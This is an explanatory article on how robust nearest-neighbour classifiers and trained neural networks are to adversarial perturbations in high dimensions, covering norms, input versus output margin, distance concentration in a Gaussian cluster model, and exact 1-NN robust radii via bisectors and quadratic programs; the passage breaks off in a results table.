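# Adversarial robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers and trained neural networks in high dimensions

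## Nearest-neighbour classifiers, neural networks and adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of a digit to a scanned image of it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier change its prediction. Two classifiers can correctly label nearly all the same inputs and still differ greatly in how large a change is needed to flip a label. On some kinds of data, this is true of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar stored example, and neural networks, which compute a label from weights learned in training.

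*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared a small neural network with a nearest-neighbour rule on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 28 × 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The network mislabelled 1.07 per cent of the unaltered test images and the nearest-neighbour rule 3.41 per cent. When an attacker could shift the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.1, the network's error rose to 81.68 per cent, but the nearest-neighbour rule's rose only to 27.06 per cent. The size of this gap depends heavily on the data. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, the network's error under attack was 81.85 per cent and the nearest-neighbour rule's was 78.25 per cent. The nearest-neighbour rule was also much worse on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images, with an error of 23.47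 per cent against the network's 9.36 per cent.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial perturbations in image networks, reporting them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation method to search for the smallest change that would make a network give a correctly labelled picture a wrong label of their choosing. For every image and every network they studied, they found a change that is hard to see. AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, labelled a series of slightly altered pictures "ostrich". Networks with a different architecture or different training data also mislabelled many of the altered images. Alqithami (October 2026), in *CÆNL*, still reported near-zero accuracy for image classifiers under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with shifts of at most 8/255 per colour value.

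### How the two classifiers work

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule (1-NN) stores a set of labelled training points and gives each new input the label of the closest one. The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) finds the k closest points and returns their most common label. Distance is normally Euclidean. An MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in d = 784 dimensions, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels.

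A neural network also maps a list of numbers to a label, but through adjustable weights. Much of the theory concerns a network with two layers:

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

Each of the m hidden units multiplies the inputs by its own weights wⱼ, adds up the products and a constant bⱼ, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function, max(0, z), is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The last layer adds up the units' outputs with weights vⱼ to give N(x). When there are two labels, +1 and −1, the sign of N(x) is the prediction, and the inputs at which N(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. As long as the same units stay active, N is a linear function of x, so the boundary consists of flat pieces. The boundary of 1-NN also consists of flat pieces, but they can lie in very different places. The network in the MNIST comparison was convolutional.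 It had two layers that apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, followed by two ordinary layers, with ReLU units throughout.

Training sets the network's weights. For a training point x with label y, the product q = y·N(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−q)) is a penalty that shrinks towards zero as q grows but never reaches it. Gradient descent starts from random weights. At each step, it computes how the average loss over the training set changes with each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. A large network can usually fit the training data with many different settings of its weights, and a training method's tendency to reach one kind of setting rather than another is called its implicit bias.

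The loss does not include distances between inputs, so training does not explicitly favour a boundary far from the data, though it may still produce one. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that training can fail to do so even when a suitable network exists. For data that form well-separated clusters in d dimensions, there is a two-layer ReLU network whose prediction flips only after a change of order √d, but gradient flow leads to a network whose prediction flips after a much smaller change.

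### Measuring a perturbation

The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule used to measure its length. If δ lists the changes to the d coordinates, its ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring signs. Shifting one MNIST pixel by 0.5 gives a length of 0.5 in both norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a smaller ℓ∞ length, 0.1, but a larger ℓ2 length, 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The ℓ2 length is always between the ℓ∞ length and √d times the ℓ∞ length, so the two can differ more in higher dimensions.

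The conversion matters when comparing results. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, and a common test on it permits ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, about 0.03. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, set their ℓ2 limit at √d × 8/255 = 1.74, the length of a change that uses the full ℓ∞ allowance on every value. That limit permits every change the ℓ∞ test permits and many others, including larger changes concentrated in a few pixels.

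The best boundary in ℓ2 may not be the best in ℓ∞. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) showed this in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* with two concentric spheres, one for each label. In ℓ2, the best boundary is the sphere midway between them. In ℓ∞, the points within a given distance of a centre form a cube, and in many dimensions the corners of a cube are much farther from its centre in ℓ2 than its faces are. If a cube resting on top of the inner sphere grows, its far corners touch the outer sphere while its sides are still short. Its centre is then equally far from both spheres in ℓ∞, and the ℓ∞-optimal boundary passes through it. With radii 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, the midway sphere keeps an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the data, while this construction puts the ℓ∞-optimal boundary within about 0.1 of the inner sphere. From here on, lengths are ℓ2 unless otherwise stated.

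The robust radius of a classifier at an input is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its prediction. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) use this definition in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* and point out that only a classifier that gives every input the same label can have a large robust radius everywhere. A useful measure must therefore also require correct predictions. Robust accuracy does this by measuring the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly both as given and under every perturbation up to a stated size.

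Robust accuracy is sensitive to the maximum perturbation length chosen. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked a convolutional network with 99.1 per cent accuracy and a nearest-neighbour rule with 96.9 per cent. The median length of the smallest successful perturbation differed moderately, at 1.1 for the network and 1.5 for the nearest-neighbour rule. With perturbations of up to 1.5 allowed, however, robust accuracy was 8 per cent for the network and 53 per cent for the nearest-neighbour rule. Part of this gap arises because the limit equals the nearest-neighbour rule's median, so about half of that rule's predictions withstand the attack, while nearly all of the network's predictions can be changed by shorter perturbations.

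The word "every" in the definition separates these measures from tests with random noise. In an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel made digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel caused every digit to be misclassified. Their results also show that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. A linear classifier misclassified 7.4 per cent of test digits, and an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel was enough to defeat it on the training images. A network with two hidden layers misclassified only 1.64 per cent of test digits, but the distortion needed was almost the same, at 0.058. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also pointed out that linear classifiers share this vulnerability, which many readers had attributed to depth.

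### Output margin and input margin

"Margin" has two meanings in this literature, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The output margin is the score for the right label minus the score for the wrong one. The input margin is the distance in input space from a correctly labelled point to the decision boundary, which equals the point's robust radius.

A linear classifier in two dimensions shows the difference. Let

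f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5,

where a positive value means label +1, and take the point (2, 1) with that label. The score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the output margin is 5. The boundary is the straight line f(x) = 0, and the shortest way to a line is at right angles to it. As *DeepFool* (2015), the paper that introduced an attack of that name, sets out, the shortest perturbation of a linear classifier is this projection onto the boundary. In formula it is −f(x)·w/‖w‖², where w = (3, 4) holds the weights and ‖w‖ = 5 is their length. Here that gives (−0.6, −0.8). The new point (1.4, 0.2) lies exactly on the line, and the step has length 1. The input margin is 1.

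Doubling every weight gives f(x) = 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10. The score at (2, 1) becomes 10, so the output margin has doubled. The line where f(x) = 0 has not moved, the shortest perturbation is still (−0.6, −0.8), and the input margin is still 1. But the logistic loss at this point has dropped from 0.0067 to 0.000045, a factor of nearly 150. Training can thus reduce the loss sharply without making the classifier more robust.

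The same holds for the two-layer ReLU network, except that doubling all its weights and constants multiplies the output by four, because each input passes through two layers. Theorists remove this arbitrary scale by fixing the length of the weight vector at one before they compare output margins. The resulting margin, called the parameter-space margin, is still measured in units of the score.

The slope of the output relates the input margin to the output margin. For a linear classifier, the input margin equals the output margin divided by ‖w‖. A network's boundary bends, so *DeepFool* treats the network as linear near the current point, steps to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The first step has length |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient, the vector of slopes at x, so a small perturbation can change the label even when the score is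 high, if the gradient is large.

In high dimensions, a classifier's score can be steep even when no single weight is large. Suppose a linear classifier on MNIST images has weights that are all +1 or −1, and that some image has an output margin of 5, as in the example above. The weight vector has length √784 = 28, so the input margin is 5/28, or about 0.18. In ℓ∞ the margin is only about 0.0064, because shifting all 784 pixels by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, regards this accumulation of small effects as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents. The explanation is incomplete for trained networks, because the score of a typical input may also grow with dimension. If the score and the slope grow at the same rate, the input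 margin does not shrink.

### Why compare with 1-NN

A 1-NN classifier has no training procedure, so its decision boundary depends only on the training points and the metric, not on a loss function, starting weights or stopping time. Each training point has a Voronoi cell, the region of input space closer to it than to any other training point. The boundary consists of the faces between cells with different labels, and every point on such a face is equidistant from the two training points whose cells it separates.

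This makes 1-NN a helpful reference for working out why a network is fragile. There are at least two possible explanations: the data may leave no room for a distant boundary, or training may not use the room available. Provided no two identical points carry different labels, 1-NN fits the whole training set, so a large robust radius at some input shows that a classifier can fit the data and still keep its boundary that far away. If a network trained on the same data has a much smaller radius there, the data alone cannot be the reason. A small radius for 1-NN does not show that a larger one is impossible, because the training points may just be sparse or noisy, and some other classifier might do better.

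1-NN also has a practical advantage, because its robust radius can be computed exactly in polynomial time, as Wang and colleagues showed. For ReLU networks the same task is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases. An attack on a network gives only an upper bound on the radius, because the attack may miss a shorter perturbation. In the MNIST comparison, the network's true error under perturbation lies between the 81.68 per cent that the attack achieved and 100 per cent, since the verification method could not certify a single image. The 27.06 per cent figure for 1-NN is exact, so any error in the comparison understates the lead of 1-NN.

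k-NN lacks some of this convenience. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes how it splits the input space into convex regions, up to one for each possible set of k training points. With 60,000 training images and k = 3, there are about 36 trillion such sets, and for larger k Wang and colleagues compute only upper and lower bounds.

1-NN classifies photographs less accurately than an ordinarily trained neural network. On 45 two-label problems that Hagai and Weiss built from CIFAR-10, 1-NN averaged 75 per cent on unaltered images and the network averaged 86 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent. 1-NN is still useful as a reference because one can derive its behaviour. Its robust radius depends only on how far an input lies from the training points that share its label and how far it lies from those that do not.

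## Distances within and between classes as dimension grows

When data form round clusters, simple formulas give the distance from an input to training points with its own label and to those with a different label. Frei and colleagues proved their result about trained networks for data of this kind.

### The cluster model

In the cluster model, data in d dimensions come from K clusters. Each cluster has a centre and a label, +1 or −1, and both labels occur. To generate a data point, one picks a cluster uniformly at random and adds independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each coordinate of its centre. The noise has the same spread in every direction, so the clusters are round.

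Frei and colleagues impose three conditions. Every centre has length √d, which gives its coordinates a typical size of 1 in any dimension. The spread σ is at most 1. The remaining condition limits the number of clusters and how closely their centres align:

K · (max |μᵢ·μⱼ| + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1) / 10.

Here μᵢ·μⱼ is the inner product of two different centres, which is zero when they are orthogonal and d when they coincide. Even with only two clusters, the condition keeps the inner product below about d/20, so the centres must be nearly orthogonal, as random directions in high dimensions usually are. For example, two centres of length 100 pointing in random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude around 100, one per cent of what it would be if they coincided.

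Some of these details only simplify the proofs. Frei and colleagues note that the centres' lengths may be roughly equal rather than identical, and that the noise need not be Gaussian as long as its component along any fixed direction is small. But the separation between the labels is essential, because without it no robust classifier would exist. The data are also easy to classify. Summing the centres, each multiplied by its label, gives the weights of a linear classifier that labels nearly every new point correctly.

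The constants in the third condition make it hard to satisfy. At d = 10,000 with exactly orthogonal centres, it allows up to 26 clusters when σ = 0.01, but it fails for any number of clusters when σ is 0.5 or 1. With σ = 1 and two clusters, it first holds at about 1.4 million dimensions. These figures are calculated from the inequality. The condition limits where the theorems about networks apply, but the distance formulas below hold without it.

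### Deriving the typical distances

Take two points from the same cluster, x = μ + σg and x′ = μ + σg′, where μ is the centre and g and g′ are lists of d independent standard normal numbers. The centre cancels in the difference, leaving x − x′ = σ(g − g′). Each coordinate of g − g′ has variance 2, so each coordinate of x − x′ contributes 2σ² to the squared distance on average. Over d coordinates this adds up to 2σ²d, and the typical distance within a cluster is

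σ√(2d).

Now take the second point from another cluster, whose centre ν lies at a distance Δ from μ. The centres no longer cancel, and the squared distance has three parts:

‖x − x′‖² = Δ² + 2σ(μ − ν)·(g − g′) + σ²‖g − g′‖².

The middle part averages zero, because the noise is as likely to push the points together as apart. The last part averages 2σ²d, as before. The typical distance between points in different clusters is therefore

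√(Δ² + 2σ²d).

If the centres are orthogonal and have length √d, Pythagoras' theorem gives Δ² = 2d, and the distance becomes √(2d(1 + σ²)).

The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *High-Dimensional Spaces (3)* (2019) derive the same formulas geometrically for σ = 1. In high dimensions, nearly all the points of a Gaussian cluster lie in a thin shell at distance √d from the centre, because there is very little volume near the centre, even though the density is highest there. The noise on a second point is almost perpendicular to the noise on the first, since a random vector of length √d has a component of only about 1 along any fixed direction. The two noise vectors and the line joining the centres are therefore nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between the points is about the sum of their squared lengths, d + d + Δ².

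### Why the distances concentrate

These typical values would say little about any particular pair of points if distances varied widely. They vary little because a squared distance is the sum of d independent contributions. The mean of the sum grows in proportion to d, while its standard deviation grows only as √d, since contributions above and below the average largely cancel out. Within a cluster, the squared distance has mean 2σ²d and standard deviation σ²√(8d). A small change in a square changes its root by that amount divided by twice the root, so the distance itself has a standard deviation of about

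σ²√(8d) / (2σ√(2d)) = σ.

The distance between two points in the same cluster grows as √d, but its fluctuation stays about σ in any dimension. For points in different clusters with orthogonal centres, the same calculation gives a fluctuation of σ√((2 + σ²)/(1 + σ²)), which is between 1.2σ and 1.4σ for every spread the model allows.

Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, checked this by simulation with σ = 1, drawing 100 random points in each of several dimensions and computing the distances between all pairs. The average distance rose from 4.41 in 10 dimensions to 141.50 in 10,000, where the formula gives 141.42. The variance changed little, from 1.10 to 0.96.

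All entries in the table are calculated from the formulas, not measured, using d = 10,000 and orthogonal centres. Each distance is followed by its standard deviation.

| Spread σ | Distance within a cluster | Distance between clusters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.41 ± 0.01 | 141.4 ± 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 70.7 ± 0.5 | 158.1 ± 0.7 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 141.4 ± 1.0 | 200.0 ± 1.2 | 1.41 |

The spread in the first row, 0.01, equals 1/√d at this dimension, a value that Frei and colleagues use in one of their examples.

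The ratio in the last column equals √(1 + 1/σ²) and does not depend on d. For a small spread it is close to 1/σ. As the spread grows, noise makes up more of both distances, and the ratio falls towards 1.

Clusters can be well separated even when the ratio is low. At σ = 1 the two distances differ by 58.6, nearly 50 times the larger standard deviation. This difference grows as √d while the fluctuations stay the same size, so the clusters become less likely to be confused as d grows. This depends on the centres moving apart as d grows. If Δ stayed fixed, the fluctuations would eventually exceed the difference.

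### Adding training points

A nearest-neighbour rule uses the closest training point, but distances concentrate, so even a large training set does not bring the nearest distance far below the typical σ√(2d). For a given input, the distances to the training points in its own cluster have a standard deviation of about 0.87σ, and the smallest of n such distances is typically no more than about √(2 ln n) standard deviations below their mean.

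With σ = 1 and d = 10,000, a thousand training points in the cluster reduce the nearest distance from 141 by about 3, and a million reduce it by between 4 and 5. Reducing it by a tenth, to 127, would take at least 10^59 points, because the chance that any given point lies so close is below e^(−136). These numbers are also calculated. The bound of e^(−136) comes from a Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability that a sum of random terms falls far from its mean. Its exponent is proportional to d, so the number of points needed for any fixed percentage reduction grows exponentially with dimension.

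*On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) describes the same effect using relative contrast, the average distance from a query to the data points divided by its distance to the nearest one. Adding data increases the contrast, but very slowly when the dimension is high.

Frei and colleagues point out that an exponentially large training set would also put training points of both labels within σ of some cluster centres, which amounts to mislabelling some points. Their theorems exclude training sets this large.

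### The objection that neighbours lose their meaning

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the ratio of a query's distance to the farthest data point to its distance to the nearest one tends to 1 as the dimension rises. This is the classic form of the objection that the nearest point may not be worth finding when all distances are nearly equal. The main condition is that the variance of the distance, or of some fixed power of it, becomes negligible compared with the square of its mean. Each distance divided by the mean distance then tends to 1. With a fixed number of data points, the smallest and largest of these quotients also tend to 1, so their ratio does too.

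The coordinates do not have to be independent, since one of their examples meets the condition even though every coordinate is correlated with every other. The effect also appears in fairly low dimensions. In simulations with a million points spread evenly over a cube, the farthest point was on the order of 10^7 times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only 4 times as far in 20 dimensions. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) still concludes that, for three common distance measures, nearest-neighbour search becomes meaningless as dimension increases.

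The theorem does apply inside a single Gaussian cluster. With σ = 1 and d = 10,000, a million training points in the input's own cluster would all be between about 136 and 146 away from it, so the farthest would be less than 1.1 times as far away as the nearest. Which point is nearest is close to arbitrary, and a slight change to the input can change it. This is a serious problem when searching a database for the single most similar picture, but a classifier needs only the label, which all these points share. A million points in the other clusters would be between about 193 and 207 away, much farther than any point in the input's own cluster.

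Beyer and colleagues noted this exception to their own result, writing that high-dimensional neighbours remain useful for classification with well-formed clusters. One cluster is then clearly closer than the rest, which are all about equally far away, as in the cluster model.

Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger (1999), in *Density-Based Indexing for Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Queries*, proved a theorem about this exception. They call two clusters stable if, as the dimension grows, the squared distance between them approaches A times the squared distance within them, where A > 1. For the cluster model with orthogonal centres, A is 1 + 1/σ², or 2 at σ = 1. If an input's cluster is stable with respect to every other cluster, the probability that the input's nearest neighbour lies in the same cluster tends to 1. They tested this with ten well-separated Gaussian clusters in 10 to 500 dimensions, using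 a method that searches the most probable cluster first. Searching one cluster found the two nearest points for all 250 queries in every dimension tested.

They also tested the method on real data, which need not form Gaussian clusters. On 650,000 astronomical records with 29 measurements each, it found the two nearest records for 94.7 per cent of queries after searching 17 per cent of the data on average. This suggests that real data can have useful cluster structure, although images typically have far more than 29 dimensions.

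Stability is more than a classifier needs. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, treat each observed point as a true position plus noise, and ask how often the noise changes which of two points is closer to a third. In the cluster model the true positions are the centres. For an input, one point from its own cluster and one from another, their formula gives the probability that the point from its own cluster is closer as

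Φ(Δ² / √(12σ⁴d + 8σ²Δ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The probability tends to 1 if Δ grows faster than d^(1/4), even if the ratio of the distances tends to 1.

This takes little contrast, as an example with d = 10,000 and σ = 1 shows. At Δ = 10, which is d^(1/4), the point from the input's own cluster is closer only 61 per cent of the time. At Δ = 40, the typical distances are 141 to the point from the input's own cluster and 147 to the other point. They differ by only 4 per cent, yet the wrong point is closer only about 6 times in a million. The cluster model has Δ = 141. With n training points instead of two, the required separation grows by a term of order √(ln n), according to the University of Edinburgh notes, which is small even for very large training sets.

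Concentration of distances alone is not a reason to distrust a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that k-NN remains reasonably accurate in practice on high-dimensional data, even though we would expect random predictions from concentration alone.

The reply holds only if the input belongs to a cluster that the training set covers. Beyer and colleagues note that without this condition, the choice of nearest cluster becomes as unstable as the choice of nearest point. In the cluster model, an input from a new cluster with an orthogonal centre would lie at a distance of about 200 from every training point at σ = 1, and its 1-NN label would be largely a matter of chance. Frei and colleagues avoid this in their theorems by requiring at least K·(ln d)² training points, enough for every cluster to appear with high probability. For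 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, that is about 2,200 points.

### Intrinsic dimension

The formulas assume noise of equal strength in all d coordinates, but in real data many coordinates are correlated. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for instance, usually have similar brightness, so changing one pixel at random rarely gives another plausible photograph. The intrinsic dimension of a data set, which is the number of directions in which the data vary locally, can be far lower than the number of coordinates.

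The other exception Beyer and colleagues made was for data with low intrinsic dimension. In one simulation, they computed up to 100 coordinates for each point from two random numbers, so all the points lay on a plane. The ratio of farthest to nearest distance stayed about the same as for two-dimensional data, however many coordinates they added.

If the noise in the cluster model acts in only s of the d directions, the distance within a cluster is σ√(2s) instead of σ√(2d), while orthogonal centres of length √d remain √(2d) apart. With d = 10,000, s = 30 and σ = 1, the distance within a cluster drops from 141 to 7.7, and the distance between clusters drops from 200 to about 142. The ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster distance therefore rises from 1.4 to 18. This calculation shows that the number of coordinates does not determine how well separated the classes are.

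Distances between images can grow as √d just because the images have more pixels. Suppose we enlarge every MNIST image from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels by replacing each pixel with four copies. The dimension d rises from 784 to 3,136, and every ℓ2 distance between two images doubles because each squared difference now counts four times. The pictures look the same, their intrinsic dimension is unchanged, and the classes are no better separated relative to their spread. The distance between classes in an image data set therefore has to be measured rather than inferred from d. An attacker can still alter all 3,136 pixels separately, so the full pixel count remains the right d for converting between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits.

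Low intrinsic dimension also does not guarantee reliable neighbours, because noise can enter through all the other coordinates. In a biological example from Vandaele and colleagues, each cell is described by 1,770 gene measurements, and the cells follow a branching path. When they linked each cell to its five nearest neighbours using all the measurements, noise produced links between separate branches. The path was much clearer when they first reduced the data to two main directions.

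Researchers can estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between points. On a plane, doubling the radius of a circle around a point quadruples the number of evenly spread neighbours inside it, and in three dimensions the number rises eightfold. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood* (Furon, 2022) uses this growth rate to define a local intrinsic dimension ℓ, where the number of neighbours within a small radius r grows as r^ℓ. For ImageNet and CIFAR photographs, each represented by a vector of 2,048 numbers computed by a neural network, ℓ was often above 30. For three other collections with about 100 numbers per item, it was often below 5. These values are for the vectors, and the intrinsic dimension of the raw pixels may differ.

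Extra training data helps less as ℓ grows. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 2^ℓ times as many points, which is 32 times as many at ℓ = 5 and about a billion times as many at ℓ = 30.

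## How far an input must move to change a nearest-neighbour prediction

The distances derived above are enough to calculate how robust 1-NN is in the cluster model. Comparing two distances gives a quick guarantee, and a little more geometry gives the exact robustness radius when each cluster has one training point. With more training points, finding the exact radius usually requires a computer.

### A guarantee from the triangle inequality

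Let x be a correctly classified input and a the nearest training point with the right label. Suppose every training point with a wrong label is at least δ farther from x than a is. Then no change to x shorter than δ/2 can flip the 1-NN prediction.

Hagai and Weiss prove this with the triangle inequality. If x moves by a distance t, its distance to a grows by at most t, and its distance to any wrong-class point shrinks by at most t. Before the move, x was closer to a than to any wrong-class point by at least δ, so it is still closer by at least δ − 2t, which is positive when t is below δ/2. Another training point may now be closer than a, but it must have the right label.

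A training point is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so its lead is the distance to the nearest point with a different label, and its robust radius is at least half that distance. Hagai and Weiss point out that many networks don't achieve even this, since tiny changes can flip a network's predictions on its own training images. They also extend the guarantee to test inputs, but only as the training set grows without limit and the nearest training point of the correct class comes arbitrarily close. In the cluster model, adding training points barely shortens the distance from a test input to the nearest such point.

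The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it also holds for a metric learned from data, provided one measures the change in the same metric. Dividing a Euclidean guarantee by √d turns it into an ℓ∞ guarantee.

### The distance to the bisector

The guarantee often understates how far x must move to change the prediction. It allows for a move that leads directly away from a and directly towards a wrong-class point b at the same time, which is possible only if x lies on the straight line between a and b.

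To get the exact distance for the pair, note that the points equidistant from a and b form a flat surface, their bisector. After a change v, the input is at least as close to b as to a when

‖x + v − b‖² ≤ ‖x + v − a‖².

Multiplying out gives a term ‖v‖² on each side. These cancel, leaving

v·(b − a) ≥ (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / 2.

Only the part of v that lies along b − a helps to satisfy this condition. The shortest v therefore points exactly in that direction, and its length is

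(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).

The numerator is a difference of squares, so the formula equals half the lead, (‖x − b‖ − ‖x − a‖)/2, multiplied by (‖x − b‖ + ‖x − a‖)/‖a − b‖. This last factor is at least 1 by the triangle inequality, so the distance to the bisector is at least the guaranteed δ/2 and can be much larger.

The shortest change is parallel to the line from a to b, which generally has a different direction from the line from x to b. Wang and colleagues found that earlier work had looked for the shortest change along the straight line from the input to a wrong-class training point. They showed that the best change on such a line can be longer than the true minimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

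### The radius in the cluster model

Suppose each cluster contributes one training point and the centres are orthogonal. The squared distance from x to the training point in its own cluster is typically 2σ²d. The squared distance from x to a wrong-class point is 2d(1 + σ²), and so is the squared distance between the two training points. The numerator of the bisector formula is then 2d whatever the spread, and the radius is

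2d / (2√(2d(1 + σ²))) = √(d / (2(1 + σ²))).

The table gives the radii for d = 10,000, calculated from the formulas rather than measured. The last column shows how far the input must move straight towards the wrong-class point to change the prediction, which is √(2d(1 + σ²))/(2 + σ²).

| Spread σ | δ/2 guarantee | Distance to the bisector | Straight towards b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
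| 0.5 | 44 | 63 | 70 |
| 1 | 29 | 50 | 67 |

For tight clusters, all three figures are nearly equal. At σ = 1, the guaranteed radius is less than 60 per cent of the true radius, and an attacker who moves the input straight towards b moves it a third farther than necessary. A change of 50 is still large, since inputs in this model typically have a length of 141.

With several wrong-class clusters, the radius is the smallest of the bisector distances, but at σ = 1 these typically vary by only one or two units. Right-class points in other clusters do not affect the radius, because the input is still closer to a than to any of them when it reaches the bisector.

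At a fixed spread, the 1-NN radius grows as √d, the same order as for the robust network that Frei and colleagues proved to exist. The radius would be larger if the stored points were the cluster centres, and the same formula would then give √(d/2), or 71, at every spread. Training points are noisy, which tilts the bisector away from the surface midway between the centres. At σ = 1, this makes the radius 29 per cent smaller than it would be with the centres.

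Almost all the difficulty for an attacker is in finding the right direction. At σ = 1, the input must move 50 towards the bisector, but random noise of length 50 would move it only about 0.5 that way.

### Several training points per class

When a class has several training points, reaching one bisector may not be enough to change the prediction. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the input x is at (0, 0), two right-class points are at a₁ = (1, 1) and a₂ = (1, −1.5), and a wrong-class point is at b = (4, 0). The right-class point nearest to x is a₁, and the nearest point on the bisector between a₁ and b is (2.1, −0.7), at a distance of 2.21 from x. That point is 2.02 from both a₁ and b but only 1.36 from a₂, so the prediction there is still right. The input must move at least 2.26, to (2.25, −0.25), before b is as close as both right-class points.

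b can determine the label only if the input is on b's side of every bisector between b and a right-class point. The region where this holds is the Voronoi cell b would have if it were the only wrong-class point. Voronoi cells are convex under Euclidean distance, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note. The point of the cell nearest the original input may lie on a face, or on an edge or corner where faces meet. The number of edges and corners can grow exponentially with dimension, so checking them one by one is infeasible for images.

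Wang and colleagues avoid listing them. For each wrong-class training point b, they look for the change v with the smallest squared length that satisfies

v·(b − aᵢ) ≥ (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − aᵢ‖²) / 2 for every right-class point aᵢ.

Finding the smallest move that brings an input closer to a given wrong-class training point than to any correct-class one is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Because the function is convex, the program can be solved in polynomial time. The robust radius is the smallest of these distances over all wrong-class points, so 1-NN needs one quadratic program per wrong-class point.

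In the cluster model one can solve the program by hand. Suppose the input's own cluster has n training points. Each difference b − aᵢ has a squared length of about 2d(1 + σ²), and any two of these differences have an inner product of about d(2 + σ²), because the noise vectors of different points are nearly perpendicular. The right-hand side of every condition is about d. By symmetry, v is some multiple λ of the sum of all the differences. Requiring v·(b − aᵢ) = d gives λ = 1/(n(2 + σ²) + σ²), and the squared length of v is nλd. The radius becomes

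√(d / (2 + σ² + σ²/n)).

With n = 1 this is the earlier formula. At σ = 1 and d = 10,000, ten training points per cluster raise the radius from 50 to about 57. Like the table, this calculation ignores small random fluctuations. The extra points are hardly any closer to the input, but the attacker now has to satisfy ten conditions at once, which moves the boundary farther away.

### The primal-dual method

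Every quadratic program has a companion, the dual problem, which approaches the same answer from below. Here the dual assigns each right-class point a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and maximises

Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ − ½‖Σᵢ λᵢ(b − aᵢ)‖²,

where cᵢ is the right-hand side of the condition for aᵢ. Whatever weights one chooses, the result is at most half the squared length of the shortest v. The best weights give exactly half the squared length, and the shortest change is then v = Σᵢ λᵢ(b − aᵢ). In the two-dimensional example the best weights are 0.55 for a₁ and 0.2 for a₂.

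This pairing is useful for both attack and verification. Any v that satisfies the conditions is a successful attack, so its length is an upper bound on the radius. A set of dual weights for every wrong-class point gives a lower bound, because it proves that no change shorter than that bound can succeed. Setting all weights except one to zero reproduces the bisector formula. Taking the largest bisector distance for each wrong-class point, and then the smallest of these values, therefore gives a lower bound without solving any program.

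Solving every program directly would still be slow. For one MNIST test image, about 54,000 training images belong to the wrong class, and each needs its own program with thousands of conditions. A commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one program with 6,000 training points. Wang and colleagues sped up the calculation in two main ways.

One approach exploits the fact that few weights are positive. A weight is positive only if the final point lies exactly on the corresponding bisector, and in a sample of 100 MNIST programs, an average of 50 weights out of about 7,600 were positive. The solver starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts the one expected to give the most improvement.

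The other was to skip programs that cannot produce a shorter change than one already found. The method sorts the wrong-class points by distance from the input and solves the program for the nearest one first, which gives a successful change. It can then skip any point whose bisector bound exceeds the length of that change. On MNIST this left an average of 2.53 programs per image and took 8.3 seconds per image. Without the sorting, it left 25.49 programs and took 36.7 seconds.

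They then compared the exact radius with estimates that take less computation, using 100 correctly classified test images from each of two data sets. The table shows mean lengths.

| Method | Type of figure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisector distances only | Lower bound | 1.370 | 1.073 |
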